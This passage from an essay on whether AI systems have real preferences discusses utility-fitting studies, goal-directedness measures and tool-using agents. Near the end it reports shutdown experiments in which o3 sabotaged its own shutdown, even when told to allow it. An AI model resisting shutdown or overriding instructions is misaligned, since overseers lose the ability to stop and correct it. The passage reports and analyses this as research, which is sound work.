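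An observer could keep attributing the goal to the robot by adding exceptions for holograms and lenses, but would probably need another exception after the next experiment. The robot's short program already explains everything it does. Adding a separate module with human-level intelligence would not help unless the module could control the laser, because the robot would go on firing at the hologram even if the module explained exactly how to get rid of it.

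### The preferences of language models

Shah's objection is not enough to dismiss recent evidence about language models, because researchers have fitted much more restricted utility functions to the models' stated preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models many pairs of outcomes, asked which outcome in each pair they preferred, and looked for a single scale of value that would account for the answers.

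The method treats the value of each outcome as slightly variable, with an average *μ* and a variance *σ*². The probability that a model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ converts the difference into a probability by means of the normal curve. If the averages are 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should prefer *x* about 69 per cent of the time. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs but only 1,000 numbers to adjust, so a good fit is not automatic.

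Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted such a scale better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled groups of three outcomes formed a circle like the apple, pear and plum. Random answers would form one 25 per cent of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. When the researchers let models answer in their own words, the largest chose the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60 per cent of the time. They concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on this work, describes the question as still disputed and notes a common assumption that the answers only reflect biases in the training data.

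The way researchers ask questions could also create some of the apparent preferences. A model that must choose between two outcomes has to favour one, even if it would otherwise call them equal. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' apparent cultural values were highly unstable when the question format changed. They also showed that GPT-4o can appear to value people of some nationalities above others when it is forced to choose, but that much of the difference disappears when it has a neutral option.

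Even perfectly consistent answers would not prove that a model prefers anything. An encyclopedia's population figures rank cities consistently, but the encyclopedia has no preference for large cities. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value, so it may rank outcomes consistently because it is answering a question about value correctly. Plunkett and colleagues also trained one model to express the preferences of a hundred invented characters. It would be better evidence if a model gave up something in its task to bring about an outcome it had ranked highly, when nobody was asking about its preferences.

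Other researchers have tested how far models pursue goals that people give them. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured what models could do on small parts of a task and compared this with how they performed on the whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can measure and stack blocks well enough to build a 30-centimetre tower, and that random stacking would reach 10. If the model builds a 25-centimetre tower when someone asks for the tallest possible, it has used three-quarters of its ability:

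(25 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.75

Most of the models tested did not fully use their abilities, and encouraging instructions made only a moderate difference. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from plain task performance. These results support separating ability from the pursuit of a goal, but they don't show what the models prefer, because people supplied the goals.

### Giving a solver tools

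Whether tools turn a solver into an agent depends on what determines their use. A theorem prover that can call a calculator still only returns proofs. But if it can rent extra computers during a search, and does so when it predicts that they will help, it pursues a small goal in the world until the search ends. It acts on the world to get a result, and it will act differently if the rental company closes or raises prices.

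Tools can change language models in the same way. Chai and Railton contrast early versions of ChatGPT, which only responded to prompts, with a system that can buy someone a cinema ticket by looking up showings and reviews, considering the person's tastes, and making the purchase. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a user could do much the same with Scientist AI by asking how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened, and asking again. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, though critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice.

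These combined systems respond to what their actions cause, unlike the prover with the rewired power supply. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on the legal liability of AI agents, argues that these agents already change their behaviour when legal penalties or rewards change, and offers a simulation where readers can watch this happen. It does not claim that the agents are conscious or that their desires matter morally. A model might respond to a penalty only because the penalty affects the task a user has set.

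Shutdown experiments come close to the test of the prover. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had OpenAI's model o3 solve simple maths problems on a computer it could control. A message warned the model that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When its instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

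o3 may only have been trying to finish the problems, although its behaviour looks like a preference for staying switched on. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made it clear in the instructions that the shutdown took priority over the problems, o3 stopped interfering. Palisade later reported that some other models still sabotaged the shutdown when told not to, in up to 97 per cent of runs. But a model can ignore an instruction in order to finish its work without valuing its own survival.

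Researchers can distinguish a preference from an assigned goal by changing the assignment and seeing what stays the same. If a model looks for the cheapest train when one user asks for it and the fastest when another does, it has no standing preference for cheap trains. If it refuses to pay with a stolen card for either user, even when refusing means failing the task, that is some evidence of a preference. The evidence would be stronger if the refusal persisted in situations unlike those in its training.
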